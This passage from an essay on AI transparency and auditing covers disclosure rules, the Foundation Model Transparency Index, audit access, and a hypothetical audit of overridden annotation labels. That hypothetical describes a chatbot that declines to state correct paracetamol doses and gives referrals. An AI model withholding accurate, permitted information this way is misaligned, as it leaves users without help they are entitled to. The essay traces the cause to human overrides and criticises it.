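| EU documentation for general-purpose models | Regulator, in outline | Regulator, in outline | Regulator, if it is a key design choice | Regulator, if they are a key design choice | Regulator, for systemic-risk models |
| EU high-risk file (from December 2027) | Regulator, if part of labelling procedures | Regulator, as labelling procedures | Regulator, if part of labelling procedures | Regulator, if used in testing | Regulator, if part of testing |
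| California AB 2013 | Nobody | Nobody | Public, if it counts as processing | Nobody | Nobody |
| China's interim measures and registration | Regulator, on inspection | Regulator | Regulator, if the annotation rules cover it | Regulator, if the annotation rules cover them | Regulator, as test questions |
| US federal procurement | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Purchasing agency, if it asks for evaluations |

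Most of the entries with an "if" depend on how the developer interprets a general phrase. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the AI Act's technical documentation, which could make those interpretations more consistent. But fuller documentation would still mainly serve the regulator. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) concludes that no single form of documentation can meet every group's needs equally well. A patients' group, for example, would need different information from what a compliance officer needs.

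### How companies score on transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose, whether or not a law requires it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 for the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They scored each company on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. Each indicator comes with notes on what a company must disclose and an example of a good answer. Companies could submit a report on their own practices. For six that didn't, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the information themselves with some help from AI agents and reviewed each item by hand.

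Three of the 100 indicators directly concern the people who produce training data. Companies are asked to name their five largest sources of new human-generated data, give the instructions for each, and explain how they pay and protect the workers and where they are. These are good questions, and the one about instructions goes further than anything on the EU's form. But a company could score 97 without answering any of them, and none covers aggregation, overrides or disagreement between annotators.

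The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon scored in the middle.

The fall in scores since 2024 is hard to interpret because both the criteria and the mix of companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also mentions the new criteria. The 11 companies other than xAI and Midjourney, which were both new to the index, averaged about 45.5, still well below the 2024 average of 58. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

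The 2023 indicators included whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues). According to Wan and colleagues, much of the new information about human labour in 2024 came from companies clarifying that they did not use any. This is useful to know, but it contributed to the rise in scores between 2023 and 2024 without revealing how people made judgments.

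### What would an auditor need?

A company could get a perfect score without disclosing enough for anyone to check a single label. An auditor would need the dated votes, guideline versions and record of overrides. They would also need to be able to interview annotators without their employer present and choose which labels to examine.

That freedom can make changed labels much easier to find. In the invented medicines dataset described earlier, the developer's medical lead overrode 38 of 2,000 labels, 30 of them among the 120 dose pairs. A random sample of 100 pairs from the whole dataset would contain about two changed labels on average. An auditor who had heard complaints about doses could sample ten of the dose pairs and expect to find two or three.

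Evaluators rarely have this kind of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) observes that recent audits of leading systems have relied mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor sends prompts and reads the replies. It argues that auditors also need access to a model's inner workings and to material such as training data, documentation and internal test results. The outside testers named in recent system cards were mostly looking for dangerous capabilities or ways past safeguards. Black-box access is very useful for that, but it is little help in finding out who decided that a correct dose was unacceptable.

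### An audit of one label

Suppose a patients' group complains that the developer's chatbot never states the daily maximum for paracetamol. An auditor with full access picks one of the dose pairs and sees that the final label favours answer 0, the referral.

The auditor first checks that this pair was in the file used for training, then opens the vote log. Three annotators chose the figure and two chose the referral. The developer says it uses majority rule, so something else must have produced the final label.

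The developer's summary lists the pair under version 2 of the guidelines, which added that "a correct dose is not harmful in itself". But the dates in the log show that the two people who chose the referral voted the day before version 2 came out. The apparent disagreement about acceptable risk could have come from a change in the instructions.

The override log shows that the medical lead set the final label, changing it to the referral four days after the last vote and entering "user safety" as the reason. The auditor asks what authority the medical lead had, and the developer produces a policy that allows corrections of "medical errors". The figure in answer 1 was correct. The medical lead could argue that leaving out a warning about liver disease is itself a medical error, but that depends on how the policy is interpreted, and nobody had recorded the argument.

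The auditor then interviews the people involved. One of the two early voters says they would have chosen the figure under version 2. The other would still have chosen the referral, because some users have liver disease. If everyone had worked from version 2, the vote would probably have been four to one. The medical lead recalls acting on advice from the company's lawyers. The auditor asks to see the advice and finds the lawyers sent it a week after the override, so it can't have been the original reason. The medical lead may have misremembered, so an auditor should compare interviews with documents from the time.

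The auditor still has to find out whether the overrides affected the chatbot. The developer retrains its reward model with all 30 dose labels restored to what the annotators chose. Before retraining, the model scored the dose figure 0.5 lower than the referral on average, which predicts that 38% of annotators would prefer the figure. After retraining, it scores the figure 0.3 higher, which predicts about 57%. The auditor also has the developer retrain the chatbot, since its priorities may not match the reward model's. If the retrained chatbot still withholds doses, the auditor will have to check whether a rubric or a written principle is the cause.

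The auditor can now report that the medical lead made the decision, against the guidelines in force and under a policy that may not have covered it. The report wouldn't establish whether the referral is the better answer. The patients' group could argue about that with the medical lead, or with whoever is willing to defend the decision, instead of blaming five annotators who mostly took the group's side.

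With black-box access, the same auditor would have learned only that the chatbot doesn't state doses. They might have read in the EU's documentation form that contractors compared answers under written guidelines, subject to expert review, which would be true but would make the override sound like a safeguard.

### Seeing without being able to act

*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) questions the assumption that people can hold a system to account once they can see inside it. The paper describes ten limits of transparency, several of which apply to annotation. Revealing a practice may change nothing if the people who learn of it have no power to act. Detailed records can harm annotators by exposing them. Companies can release so much material that readers miss the important part. A system may also change before anyone has finished studying it, which is a serious problem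 when guidelines change as often as Apple's did.

They propose instead looking across a system as well as inside it, at how people, institutions and machines work together. The audit of one label did this by tracing the decision from the vote file to the guidelines, the medical lead and the lawyers. The vote file alone would have shown a split vote and the result, but not the reason for it.

The objection is strongest against the public documents, since a person who read a complete EU training summary and a complete AB 2013 disclosure still could not dispute a single label. It is weaker against disclosure in general. Meta withdrew its rules on romantic conversations with children after they leaked, even though nobody outside the company had a legal right to see them. But readers could recognise that problem without technical skill, and a large news agency was asking about it. A less conspicuous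 judgment, such as a preference for answers that give a referral over answers that give a dose, would be much harder to make into a news story.

Audits can also fail by reassuring everyone without anyone having examined what the organisation did. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of public life. Auditors often could not judge the quality of the work, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling quality, which Power called "the control of control". He also described how some organisations set up a compliance office that satisfies the auditors and leaves the real work unchanged, while in others people reshape their work around what the auditors can measure.

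In a ritual audit of the painkiller data, the auditor would confirm that the developer has guidelines, trains its annotators, reports good agreement between them and logs its overrides, but would not read the pair. China's requirement to check samples of labels for accuracy is more demanding because someone has to look at the labels themselves. But the checker compares them with the annotation rules, so labels that follow a bad rule would pass.

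Checking systems is still useful despite Power's argument, which is interpretive, though it isn't enough for a full audit. A regulator can't read millions of preference pairs, but a systems check would reveal in an afternoon whether a company has no override log at all, and that is worth knowing.

### When has disclosure worked?

A common reply to these criticisms is that disclosure works when it reaches someone who has standing to complain, can understand it and can force a change. New York City's Local Law 144 is close to a test of this claim. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary.

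For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their software is covered. An employer can conclude that it has nothing to publish if it decides that a person makes the final choice.

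In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city was enforcing the law. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department could impose penalties, but it relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Job applicants were entitled to complain but rarely had any way of knowing that a tool had assessed them.

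An audit that needed no disclosure by the companies had a better outcome. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed that commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii was much worse at identifying the gender of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products after the companies had updated them and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The three companies might have improved anyway, but the contrast suggests that being named made a difference.

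The *Gender Shades* auditors had the skill to build a test, and publicity gave them some power. They also had an accepted standard, since nobody defended misclassifying women as a reasonable difference of opinion. A developer whose model is criticized for withholding paracetamol doses can defend that choice as caution. Unlike the *Gender Shades* auditors, its critics need internal records to show that the choice departed from the developer's own guidelines or from what most annotators thought.

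In Europe, the AI Office can now request some of those records and fine companies that refuse. It is unclear whether the office will ask about annotation, or who could prompt it to. Article 89 of the Act's 2024 text gives companies that build on a general-purpose model the right to complain about its provider. The pharmacy with the reticent chatbot would qualify, but the article gives no equivalent right to the person with toothache.
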